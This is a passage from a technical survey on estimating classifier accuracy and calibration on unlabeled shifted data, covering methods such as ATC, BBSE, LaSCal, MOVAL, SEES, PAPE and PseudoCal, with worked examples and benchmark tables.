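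MaNo is hard to recommend because its performance depends on the network architecture. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, *MANO* reports an average $R^2$ of .996 for its own method and .995 for the nuclear norm, using three ResNets. The later benchmark used other networks and found .892 for MaNo, with a low of .803 on one of them, while the nuclear norm scored .992.

The regression must also hold on shifts it was not fitted to. Plots in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* show that, after a fit on corruptions alone, natural test sets lie close to the line for the nuclear norm. For ATC and DoC, sketches and ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the usual biases, fall farther from the line. However, the Fréchet distance also did well on corruptions but failed on natural shifts, so a user should hold out some naturally shifted data to check the line.

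Predictions spread evenly over the classes indicate high accuracy only if the true labels are spread evenly too. With two classes, a classifier that is always correct and fully confident has a nuclear norm of 1 when the classes are equally common, but 0.95 when they are split 80 to 20. The benchmark tested the effect of imbalance with a Vision Transformer on increasingly unequal versions of the corrupted ImageNet data, using the line fitted to the balanced data. The nuclear norm remained reliable as long as the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, and became less reliable below that ratio. AC and DoC kept their relation to accuracy at every level of imbalance tested.

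Correlation is enough for one task, choosing among several networks for the same unlabeled data, because only the order matters. The benchmark measured how well each score orders the networks with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is entirely right. On ImageNet and its variants, ATC scored .942 and the nuclear norm .935. On three harder tasks, including tumor detection in tissue from another hospital, ATC dropped to .551 and the nuclear norm only to .856. Average energy was close to useless on ImageNet-V2, at −.230.

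### Checking the distance to the source data

Every score above relies on the classifier's last layer, and networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, add a check that does not use confidence at all. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer:

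1. For each validation input, find the 25 training inputs with the nearest embeddings and average the distances to them.
2. Set a limit that 99% of these averages stay below.
3. Compute the same average for each target input, and count the prediction as wrong if it exceeds the limit.
4. Apply ATC to the rest.

The estimated accuracy is the fraction of target inputs that are within the distance limit and above the confidence threshold. In the ten-score example, five target scores were above ATC's threshold. If one of those five inputs is beyond the distance limit, the estimate drops from 50% to 40%. The distance check can never raise an estimate. It can lower one by about one percentage point even without a shift, because the limit is set so that 1% of validation inputs lie beyond it.

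Some classes form tighter clusters than others, so a refined version sets a limit for each class. Roschewitz and Glocker tested both versions on between 18 and 259 networks per task. MAE in points:

| Source and shift | ATC | With one limit | With a limit per class | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, repeat collection (V2) | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, sketches | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
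| ImageNet-A | 26.8 | 23.2 | 18.0 | 31.7 |
| Entity-13, unseen subclasses | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 |
| Living-17, unseen subclasses | 18.0 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
| Handwritten digits, house numbers | 49.5 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Photographs, paintings and drawings (PACS) | 46.0 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 7.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

With a separate limit for each class, the check reduced ATC's error by a median of 30% across the tasks. The gains were largest where the target data differed most from the source, as when a network trained on handwritten digits classifies digits from house numbers. They were smaller on unseen subclasses. The embedding of an unfamiliar dog breed can fall among those of known dogs or of another animal, and then neither distance nor confidence reveals the error.

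The check increased the error on the wildlife camera images because some of the 182 classes were missing from the validation set, so the limits did not describe the source data properly. On PACS it nearly halved the error, but Roschewitz and Glocker warn that under such extreme shifts it may discard too many inputs, including some that the network classifies correctly. They defend this bias by arguing that a false alarm is better than misplaced trust, which is persuasive for a hospital but less so for a service where every alarm stops production.

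The distance also reduced the error of an estimator that uses no confidence scores, the rate at which two separately trained networks agree, by a median of 13%, so it seems to add information of its own. Computing the distance requires access to the network's inner layers and either its training data or a stored sample of embeddings. A user who receives only softmax outputs from a vendor will not have this access.

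## When class proportions change

A change in class proportions makes a classifier's probabilities wrong even if they were exactly right on the source data. The probability that an input belongs to a class depends partly on how common the class is, and training builds the source proportions into the classifier's outputs. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of case-control studies, whose mix of sick and healthy people does not match the mix in the real population.

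Suppose a class makes up half of the source data, and the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of belonging to it. If the class's share falls to 10% while the inputs within each class stay the same, the correct probability is only 31%. Bayes' rule gives the correction in terms of odds:

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{p_S}{1-p_S}\cdot\frac{q/(1-q)}{\pi/(1-\pi)},$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the input's probabilities on source and target, and $\pi$ and $q$ are the class's shares there. In the example, the odds fall from 4 to 4 × 1/9 = 0.44, which is a probability of 0.31. With several classes, let $w_k = q_k/\pi_k$ be the factor by which the share of class $k$ changes. The corrected probability is

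$$p_{T,k}(x) = \frac{w_k\,p_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}.$$

Even the best possible classifier, calibrated on the source, can be miscalibrated on the target when class proportions change. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example with two classes that are equally common on the source but split 20 to 80 on the target. On the target, an input that the classifier scores at 50% has an 80% chance of belonging to the more common class.

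Average confidence (AC) sometimes still estimates accuracy correctly when class proportions change. Under label shift, the classifier still gets the same fraction of each class right, so its accuracy changes only if it is more accurate on some classes than others. For example, a two-class classifier might always give its prediction 80% confidence and be right on 80% of each class. If one class shrinks from 50% to 10% of the data, predictions of that class are right only 31% of the time and predictions of the other class 97% of the time, but accuracy and mean confidence both remain 80%.

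The classes do differ in difficulty in the X-ray example from the beginning, where 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of the others have cloudy X-rays. When label shift cut the share of pneumonia from 50% to 10%, accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Suppose the classifier's probabilities are exactly right on the source:

| X-ray | Prediction | Share of target | Confidence | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
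| Cloudy | Pneumonia | 36% | 75% | 25% |
| Clear | No pneumonia | 64% | 87.5% | 98.4% |
| Mean | | | 83% | 72% |

AC is 11 points too high, while the mean of the corrected probabilities is exactly right. This mean must use the corrected probability of the class the classifier originally predicted. For a cloudy X-ray, the classifier predicts pneumonia, but the larger corrected probability is now the 75% for no pneumonia. Averaging the larger probabilities gives 90%, which is the accuracy of a different classifier that predicts no pneumonia for cloudy X-rays.

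### Estimating the new proportions

The correction requires the target proportions, which are unknown without labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover them from the predicted labels. Their method, black box shift estimation (BBSE), relies on the fact that under label shift a classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before:

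1. On the validation set, compute the share of inputs that belong to class $j$ and receive the prediction $i$, for every pair of classes. These shares form the confusion matrix $C$.
2. On the target, compute the share of predictions that name each class, and call this list $\mu$.
3. Solve $Cw = \mu$ for the factors $w$.
4. Multiply each source share by its factor to get the target share.

For the X-rays, the equations are

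$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.15 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 \\ 0.64 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the solution is $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 1.8$. Pneumonia therefore makes up 0.2 × 50% = 10% of the target. With two classes there is a shortcut. The share of cloudy X-rays is $0.9q + 0.3(1-q)$, so

$$q = \frac{0.36 - 0.3}{0.9 - 0.3} = 0.1.$$

The share of predictions a classifier assigns to a class can be a poor estimate of that class's true share. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a classifier usually predicts pneumonia in 0.1% of patients, but in January it predicts pneumonia in 5%. If it detects 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of patients without pneumonia, the true rate in January is 8.3%.

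Saerens and colleagues use the probabilities instead of the predicted labels. Their procedure, a form of expectation maximization (EM), alternates between correcting every target probability for the current guess of the class proportions and taking the mean of the corrected probabilities as the next guess. The guess for pneumonia starts at 50%, falls to 35%, 27%, 22% and then 19%, and eventually settles at 10%.

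Unlike BBSE, EM needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose the X-ray classifier were overconfident and gave pneumonia a 95% probability for cloudy X-rays and 2% for clear ones. EM's estimate would then settle at 33%, but BBSE's would still be 10% because the predicted labels are the same. The usual remedy is to calibrate on the source data first, for example with temperature scaling plus an offset for each class.

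Calibration for this purpose has to cover every class's probability, because a correct top probability does not determine the rest. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes complete calibration, which covers the whole list of probabilities, from weaker kinds that cover only the confidence or one class at a time. Jeong, An and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, avoid depending on the deployed classifier's probabilities. They study streams of unlabeled data and train a second, calibrated classifier only to estimate the class proportions.

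### From proportions to accuracy

Once the factors $w$ are available, accuracy can come from the corrected probabilities, as in the table above, or from the validation labels. The second way counts each validation example $w_k$ times, where $k$ is its true class:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{y_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i\}.$$

In the X-ray example, correctly classified patients with pneumonia make up 45% of the source data, and correctly classified patients without it make up 35%. The estimated accuracy is 0.2 × 45% + 1.8 × 35% = 72%. This calculation uses no confidence scores, so overconfidence cannot affect it as long as the proportions come from BBSE. The corrected probabilities require calibration, but they give a probability for each prediction. The estimated proportions can also replace the source mix in COTT, which otherwise assumes that the mix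 has not changed.

An error in the estimated class proportions causes a smaller error in the accuracy estimate. The classifier gets 90% of pneumonia cases right and 70% of the others, so overestimating the share of pneumonia by 5 points raises the accuracy estimate by 1 point. If the classifier were equally accurate on both classes, the error in the proportions would not affect the estimate.

### When the correction fails

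The shortcut formula divides by the difference between two rates, 0.9 and 0.3. With 1,000 target X-rays, the share of cloudy ones has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which becomes 2.5 points in the estimate of pneumonia's share. If the rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the estimate's standard error would be about 16 points. A matrix with this problem is called ill-conditioned.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general version. Let $n$ be the number of validation examples, $m$ the number of target inputs, $K$ the number of classes and $\sigma$ the smallest singular value of $C$, which is zero if the matrix has no inverse. With high probability and enough validation data,

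$$\|\hat{w}-w\|^2 \le \frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n} + \frac{K\log m}{m}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. Halving $\sigma$ makes the limit four times as large. Even for a perfect classifier, $\sigma$ equals the share of the rarest source class, so rare classes are a difficulty in themselves. The term $\|w\|^2$ means that larger shifts need more validation data.

If the classifier never predicts some rare class, $C$ has a row of zeros and no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest using average probabilities instead of predicted labels, since a class can receive some probability without ever being the top prediction. One can also merge classes and estimate only their combined share. The share of a class that was absent from the source can't be estimated, because there are no source examples to show how the classifier treats it.

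Chance can also produce impossible answers. If only 29% of the target X-rays were cloudy, the formula would give pneumonia a share of −1.7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative factors to zero. With a large sample, however, a negative share suggests that the shift is not label shift, because no mix of the two patient groups can produce fewer than 30% cloudy X-rays.

Changes within the classes are more dangerous when they produce plausible numbers. Suppose the share of pneumonia stays at 50%, but a new machine raises the share of cloudy X-rays among patients without pneumonia from 30% to 40%. The overall share of cloudy X-rays rises to 65%. BBSE treats the increase as a rise in pneumonia and estimates its share at 58%. The accuracy estimate then rises from 80% to 82%, while the true accuracy falls to 75%.

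After reweighting, the source inputs should resemble the target inputs. Lipton and colleagues propose checking this with a statistical test on the inputs or their features. In this example, the test would have to compare more than cloudiness, which matches exactly after reweighting.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption. It treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and assumes only the subclass proportions change. For instance, if pneumonia has a mild and a severe form, the typical pneumonia X-ray may change because the severe form becomes more common. This covers some changes within classes, but not a new machine that alters the X-rays of every subclass.

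### Measuring and reducing calibration error with LaSCal

The same factors make it possible to estimate calibration error on the target without labels. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, do this separately for each class. Take the inputs to which the classifier gives class $k$ a probability in some bin $B$. Under label shift, the fraction of them that belong to class $k$ on the target is

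$$P_T(y=k \mid p_k\in B) = \frac{w_k\,P_S(y=k,\;p_k\in B)}{P_T(p_k\in B)}.$$

The numerator comes from labeled source data and the denominator from unlabeled target data. For pneumonia and cloudy X-rays, the result is 0.2 × 0.45 / 0.36 = 25%, while the classifier gives 75%, a gap of 50 points. LaSCal combines these gaps over all bins and classes, then chooses the temperature that minimizes the total on the target.

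The team tested LaSCal with four networks on each of four datasets. Some classes were more common than others in the source data, but all were equally common in the target data. In the two CIFAR source sets, the most common class had ten times as many images as the rarest. Each figure is an average over the four networks. The metric sums squared calibration errors over the classes, so the figures cannot be compared with ECE or across datasets.

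| Data | Raw scores | Temperature from source | EM with source calibration | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Product reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal always beat a temperature fitted on the source, but EM with source calibration did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and the product reviews. LaSCal's huge gain on CIFAR-100 is doubtful. Popordanoska and colleagues found that its temperature there was much higher than the other methods' and suspect a problem with the optimization. A very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability near 1%. When all classes are equally common, these probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated for each class, but AC would be near 1% for networks that are right 45% to 50% of the time. The published figures are not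 enough to tell whether the temperature was that high.

Calibration of the top probability matters more for AC. On the product reviews, one network had an ECE of 19.1% with raw scores, 3.5% after temperature scaling on the source and 2.8% with LaSCal, a small improvement over ordinary scaling. Because a temperature cannot change which class comes first, the method can lower the 75% for a cloudy X-ray toward 50%, but not to the correct 25%.

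LaSCal's estimate of the calibration error may be more useful than its temperature. In a test on images of lymph nodes, the source data had five negative images for every positive one, and the team varied the target data from that ratio to one negative for every four positives. The label-free estimate stayed close to the true calibration error throughout, though it became noisier as the shift grew. The estimate was too high with only 1,000 examples, and the team cites about 4,000 as sufficient.

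In a harder test, the product reviews came from new users and the wildlife images from new locations, so the inputs changed along with the proportions. LaSCal still had a lower average error than source temperature scaling, at 3.2 against 6.6 on reviews and 14.4 against 17.5 on wildlife. But on the wildlife images, isotonic regression fitted separately for each class on the source had an average error of only 6.9, so a more flexible correction can beat a temperature fitted to the target.

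### Separate parameters for each predicted class

Even before class proportions change, a network trained on classes of unequal size often mistakes rare classes for common ones, but seldom the reverse. This explains the mix of overconfidence and underconfidence that DoC's single offset could not correct. A single temperature or threshold cannot correct it either. *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2022) fits a separate temperature, offset or threshold for each predicted class.

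Suppose a classifier makes these 1,000 predictions on the validation set:

| Predicted class | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 90% | 80% |
| Rare | 100 | 60% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 87% | 81% |

DoC subtracts 6 points from the mean confidence. If half of the target predictions are for the rare class, and the confidence and accuracy in each row stay the same, DoC estimates an accuracy of 69%, while the true accuracy is 85%. Separate offsets of −10 points for the common class and +30 points for the rare class give the correct estimate of 85%.

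The other versions work the same way. For each predicted class $j$, the class-specific temperature $T_j$ makes mean confidence equal to accuracy on the validation examples predicted as $j$. The class-specific threshold $t_j$ makes the fraction of those examples with scores above it equal to the same accuracy. Because the predicted class determines which parameter to use, the method needs no target labels and leaves every prediction unchanged.

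Li and colleagues built these versions into MOVAL (October 2026). Of the 197 target sets in their tests, 190 are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and seven are collections of skin-lesion images. They trained the CIFAR networks on long-tailed data, in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. On average over all sets and four confidence scores, separate parameters helped most when temperature scaling came before ATC, lowering the MAE from 4.5 to 2.9 points. They lowered it from 4.4 to 3.5 for ATC alone and from 7.3 to 7.1 for temperature scaling alone.

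These averages say little about the skin lesions, which make up less than 4% of the target sets. With maximum probability as the score, the MAE with one shared parameter and with separate ones was:

| Target data | Temperature | Offset (DoC) | Threshold (ATC) | Temperature, then threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 6.5 → 7.1 | 11.7 → 10.9 | 4.1 → 3.5 | 5.0 → 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 6.1 → 5.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 | 4.2 → 3.9 | 2.7 → 2.2 |
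| Skin lesions, other collections | 11.0 → 11.1 | 15.3 → 15.1 | 8.3 → 6.0 | 6.9 → 4.7 |

Separate thresholds helped on all three, and by the most points on skin lesions. In the 2022 paper, they lowered ATC's error on six skin-lesion collections from 7.1 to 5.8 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's advertised 18% improvement for skin lesions is this same difference.

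The CIFAR tests are also weaker evidence about label shift than they seem, because only the training data were long-tailed. The validation and test sets kept their original, equal class proportions, so the class mix did not change between them. Li and colleagues did test a severe change by using only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes as the target. Separate parameters reduced the error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still far too large to be useful.

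Class-specific calibration cannot fully correct for label shift because it assumes that predictions of each class are right as often on the target as on the source. In the X-ray example, predictions of pneumonia are right 75% of the time on the source and 25% on the target. Because the classifier's confidence already matches its accuracy for each predicted class on the source, separate parameters for each class change nothing, and the estimate stays at 83%. When only the two rarest CIFAR classes are present, every prediction of the other eight is wrong, although many such predictions were right on the validation set. BBSE instead uses the accuracy within each true class, which stays constant under label shift.

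Li and colleagues describe MOVAL as comparatively robust to changes in class proportions, but advise a manual review when the estimated proportions differ substantially from those of the validation set. The evidence supports this advice better than it supports the claim of robustness. Li and colleagues also recommend about 60 validation examples per class. When some classes have too few, MOVAL can group classes with similar numbers of predictions and fit one parameter to each group.

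### When labels and a few features change together

Class proportions often change by different amounts in different groups. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others. This is not label shift, because the customers who leave now come from a different mix of states. It isn't covariate shift either, because customers in a given state are now more or less likely to leave than before.

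The team calls this a sparse joint shift. The labels and a small set of features $x_I$ may change together in any way, but the distribution of all other features, given the label and $x_I$, stays the same. Label shift is the special case with no changing features. The factor $w$ now depends on the class and on $x_I$, and the team's method, SEES, estimates it without knowing which features changed. For features with a limited number of values, it works as follows:

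1. Pick a candidate set of features.
2. Find a factor for each combination of class and feature values, so that the reweighted source matches the target in how often the predictions and feature values occur together.
3. Repeat for other candidate sets and keep the one with the best match.
4. Apply its factors to the classifier's errors on the labeled source data.

The solution is unique only if the unchanged features still distinguish the classes, much as BBSE requires an invertible confusion matrix. This rules out shifts in which most features change.

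Chen and colleagues tested SEES on a classifier that predicts the results of COVID-19 tests. In the source data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target data, the researchers raised the rate to 50% for younger people and 80% for older people, to imitate a variant more harmful to old people. Accuracy changed by 15.5 points. SEES estimated a change of 16.7 points and correctly identified age as the feature involved. BBSE, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3 points, and KLIEP, which estimates density ratios under covariate shift, estimated only 1.6.

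The advantage was smaller on real shifts. The team trained boosted-tree models on data from one US state or year and estimated the change in accuracy in another state or year. The table gives errors, in points, as root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily than the MAE. SEES-c is a version for continuous features, and SEES-d is the version described above.

| Task | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
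|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, other states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, other states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, other years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

SEES-c was best on all three tasks, while SEES-d did slightly worse than BBSE on insurance. In simulations of pure label shift, BBSE was slightly better than both versions because it has fewer factors to estimate. The errors of SEES often grew as more features changed. SEES suits tables with meaningful columns such as age or state. It is much harder to apply to photographs, where a small change in lighting alters thousands of pixels.

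## Repairing calibration without target labels

LaSCal adapts a temperature to new class proportions, but it assumes that the inputs within each class stay the same. Under covariate shift, a user can instead weight the validation examples so that they resemble the target, then refit the calibration map (the function that turns a raw score into a calibrated one):

1. Pool the validation inputs with the unlabeled target inputs.
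2. Train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to tell which of the two sets an input comes from. Let $h(x)$ be its probability that $x$ comes from the target.
3. Turn this probability into an estimate of the density ratio.
4. Refit the calibration map on the validation labels, counting each example as many times as its weight.
5. Apply the new map to the target scores and average the results.

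With $n_S$ validation inputs and $n_T$ target inputs, the weight in step 3 is

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

The second fraction is the number of target inputs per source input at $x$ in the pool, and the first corrects for the sizes of the two sets.

This fixes the example in which two groups share a confidence of 0.8. The classifier is right on 90% of group A and 60% of group B. Take 900 inputs with this confidence from each distribution, 600 from A and 300 from B on the source, and the reverse on the target. A good domain classifier gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, so the weights are 0.5 and 2. The classifier got 540 validation inputs right in A and 180 in B. The weighted accuracy is

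$$\frac{0.5\times 540 + 2\times 180}{0.5\times 600 + 2\times 300} = \frac{630}{900} = 0.7.$$

The new map turns 0.8 into 0.7, the true accuracy on the target. Weighting can recover this value because the domain classifier uses the inputs themselves, not just the confidence scores. The map still gives both A and B 0.7, so it is right only on average over the two groups.

Importance weighting does not use the map and instead averages correctness over the validation set with the same weights. The two approaches agree if the weights are exact, but otherwise the map has an advantage because it gets the frequency of each score by counting the target scores directly. Suppose the domain classifier's errors double both weights, to 1 and 4. The map still turns 0.8 into 0.7, but importance weighting overstates how common these inputs are on the target by a factor of two.

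### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't cover target inputs that never occur in the source. If a new group C appears with a confidence of 0.8, no validation example represents it, and the map gives it 0.7 whatever its accuracy.

Extreme weights are a more common problem. If 10 of 1,000 validation examples have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, the 10 make up half of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size gives

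$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 39,$$

so the sample is about as informative as 39 equally weighted examples. For an accuracy near 80%, the standard error rises from 1.3 points to about 6.4. Errors in the domain classifier also grow when it is nearly certain. With equal sample sizes, a probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 19 and a probability of 0.98 gives 49.

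Such weights are common with images because a network can easily tell two collections apart, as with the X-rays in the pneumonia study. A near-perfect domain classifier would give almost every source X-ray a weight near zero, so a few unusual ones would determine the result.

Weighting also gives a wrong answer if the label probabilities change. In the example with cloudy and clear X-rays, the weights are 0.6 and 1.6, which give a weighted accuracy of 83%. This is 11 points too high if the shift was a label shift.

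### How much data weighted calibration needs

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove a guarantee for the case where someone knows the exact weights. They sort the source scores into $B$ bins of roughly equal size and take the weighted frequency of the outcome in each bin, where the outcome could be that a prediction is right. If every weight lies between $L$ and $U$ and the number of labeled examples $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the error in every bin is at most

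$$c\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^2\sqrt{\frac{B\,\ln(6B/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

for some constant $c$. The guarantee holds for any classifier and any distribution, but it weakens quickly as the weights spread out. In the two-group example, $U/L$ is 4, so the limit is 16 times as high as it would be without a shift, and it takes 256 times as many labels to bring it back down. Actual errors can be far smaller than this worst case.

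For estimated weights, Gupta and colleagues prove only that the error approaches zero as the number of examples grows, provided that the estimates converge to the true weights everywhere. This result gives no bound on the error for a user with a few thousand examples.

They also prove that temperature scaling cannot have such a guarantee, even without a shift and with unlimited data. It keeps distinct scores distinct, and a continuous score rarely occurs twice, so no number of labels is enough to determine the accuracy at each score. Binning avoids the problem by pooling scores. The lack of a guarantee matters less for AC, which needs only the mean confidence to match the accuracy.

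### PAPE

In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) combine these steps into a complete estimator, Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). PAPE passes the recalibrated probabilities to CBPE, which computes an expected confusion matrix. The accuracy estimate is the average, over all examples, of the recalibrated probability of the predicted class. The team developed PAPE for binary classifiers on tabular data, and it uses boosted trees for both the domain classifier and the calibration map.

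The map does not have to preserve the order of the scores, because PAPE uses it only to estimate performance and does not change the classifier's predictions. As with the corrected probabilities under label shift, a predicted class can have a probability below 50% after mapping, and the average must still use that class's probability.

The team's proofs give a limit on the error in terms of the weights. If the map has a calibration error of at most $\alpha$ on the weighted source data, the bias of the accuracy estimate is at most

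$$\alpha + \mathbb{E}_S\big|\hat w(X) - w(X)\big|.$$

The limit can be very loose. A domain classifier that learns nothing gives every input a weight of 1. In the two-group example, the limit is then 67 points, although the estimate is only 10 points off.

For the main test, Białek and colleagues took five prediction tasks, such as income and employment, from US census data for all 50 states. They trained five kinds of classifier on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on labeled data from 2016, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After removing small datasets and classifiers that performed worse than chance, they were left with 959 pairs of dataset and classifier and 36,557 batches.

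The errors below are in standard errors instead of percentage points. One standard error is how much the accuracy of a batch of 2,000 typically varies by chance, or about 0.9 points for a classifier with 80% accuracy.

| Estimator | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.88 |
| COT | 2.10 | 4.31 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.79 |
| Fitted DoC | 1.13 | 1.80 |
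| CBPE (AC after source recalibration) | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.40 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.28 |

PAPE's mean absolute error of 0.97 is low, because even if accuracy had never changed, chance alone would have given the estimator that assumes no change an error of about 0.8. Compared with CBPE, weighting lowered the mean absolute error by 10% and the root-mean-square error by 27%, so its main benefit is preventing large errors. PAPE's advantage was also greatest on batches where accuracy had changed a lot. When the change was within two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough.

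ATC barely beat assuming no change, and COT did worse. This agrees with simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, in which AC beat ATC on simple tabular data. COT may have been at a disadvantage, because the team describes it as matching the classifier's own scores, whereas Lu and colleagues calibrate the scores first.

These shifts favored PAPE. The people in each target batch lived in the same state as those in the validation data and answered the survey only one or two years later, so the two groups overlapped heavily. A second test used eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark, whose shifts need not be covariate shifts. The mean absolute error for accuracy was 1.52 for PAPE, 1.59 for importance weighting, 1.74 for fitted DoC and 1.79 for CBPE. However, the team pooled the original and shifted populations in both the test data and the labeled data used to fit the estimators. The estimators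 were therefore fitted with labels from the shifted population, so the test is weak evidence of how well they work on a target without labels.

PAPE beat importance weighting by a small margin for every kind of classifier in the census test. One reason is that averaging probabilities, as PAPE does, adds less noise than averaging labels of 0 or 1, as importance weighting does. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE has the lower variance when there is no shift, but their proof treats the calibration map as exact. In practice the map comes from the same weighted labels, which adds noise. When they estimated AUC on one census dataset with batches of 100 to 5,000 people, small batches hurt importance weighting the most.

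### Weighted temperatures for neural networks

Two papers had already applied weighting to neural networks in 2020. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* adds weights to existing methods such as temperature scaling. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (CPCS) combines weighting with domain adaptation, which trains a network on unlabeled target inputs along with the labeled source data. Adaptation can make the two sets' features more alike, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

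Adaptation also changes the classifier, so results for adapted networks may not apply to an unadapted one. It can make calibration worse, too. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, compared adaptation methods on Office-Home, a set of pictures of 65 kinds of objects in four styles, from clip art to photographs. The methods that raised accuracy on the new style also raised the ECE.

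Their own method, TransCal, trains a logistic regression on the network's features to separate source from target, then looks for the temperature with the lowest weighted ECE on the validation set. CPCS instead minimizes a weighted Brier score, which mixes calibration with how well the predictions separate right from wrong. TransCal adds two safeguards:

- It raises every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a weight of 100 becomes 10 and a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.1. With $\lambda = 0$, all weights are 1 and the target has no influence.
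- It corrects for chance using averages that it knows in advance. Density ratios should average 1 on the source, for example, so if they average 1.2 in the validation sample, TransCal adjusts the estimated calibration error for the excess.

TransCal chooses $\lambda$ and the temperature together to minimize the estimated calibration error. This is questionable because the choice of $\lambda$ can lower the estimate by giving less weight to badly calibrated examples, even if those examples are common in the target data.

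On Office-Home, a network adapted with a method called CDAN had an average ECE of 26.8% before calibration. Ordinary temperature scaling on the source, which ignores the target, lowered it to 16.8%. CPCS did worse, at 19.8%, and TransCal lowered it to 13.5%. A temperature fitted with target labels reached 6.2%. On product reviews, with a different product category as the target, the ECE was 16.7% before calibration, 9.2% with ordinary scaling and 5.9% with TransCal.

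Wang and colleagues report calibration errors, not accuracy estimates. But AC's error cannot exceed the ECE, so after TransCal, AC would have been off by at most 13.5 points on average on Office-Home and 5.9 on the reviews. The true errors could be much smaller.

### Synthetic labels from target images

PseudoCal needs neither weights nor source data. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, create a labeled set from the target images themselves:

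1. Let the network predict a class for every target image.
2. Blend pairs of images with different predicted classes, 65% of one and 35% of the other.
3. Label each blend with the predicted class of the image that makes up 65% of it.
4. Run the network on the blends and fit a temperature to these labels in the usual way.

Suppose the network classifies one picture as a cat and another as a dog. PseudoCal blends 65% of the cat picture with 35% of the dog picture, then counts the network's prediction for the blend as correct if it is "cat" and as an error if it is "dog". Without blending, every prediction would match its own label, so the best temperature would shrink toward zero and push all confidences to 100%.

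The method relies on the cluster assumption, which is that images of one class lie close together and errors occur mainly near class boundaries. Blending moves an image toward a boundary, so an image whose prediction changes easily was probably near one already, and the network is more likely to be wrong about it.

Hu and colleagues tested PseudoCal on several adapted networks. Besides Office-Home, they used DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. ATDOC, BNM and MCC are adaptation methods. The table gives the average ECE on the target, in percent:

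| Data and network | Raw | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | PseudoCal | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ATDOC | 11.8 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Office-Home, BNM | 26.8 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
| Office-Home, MCC | 14.8 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
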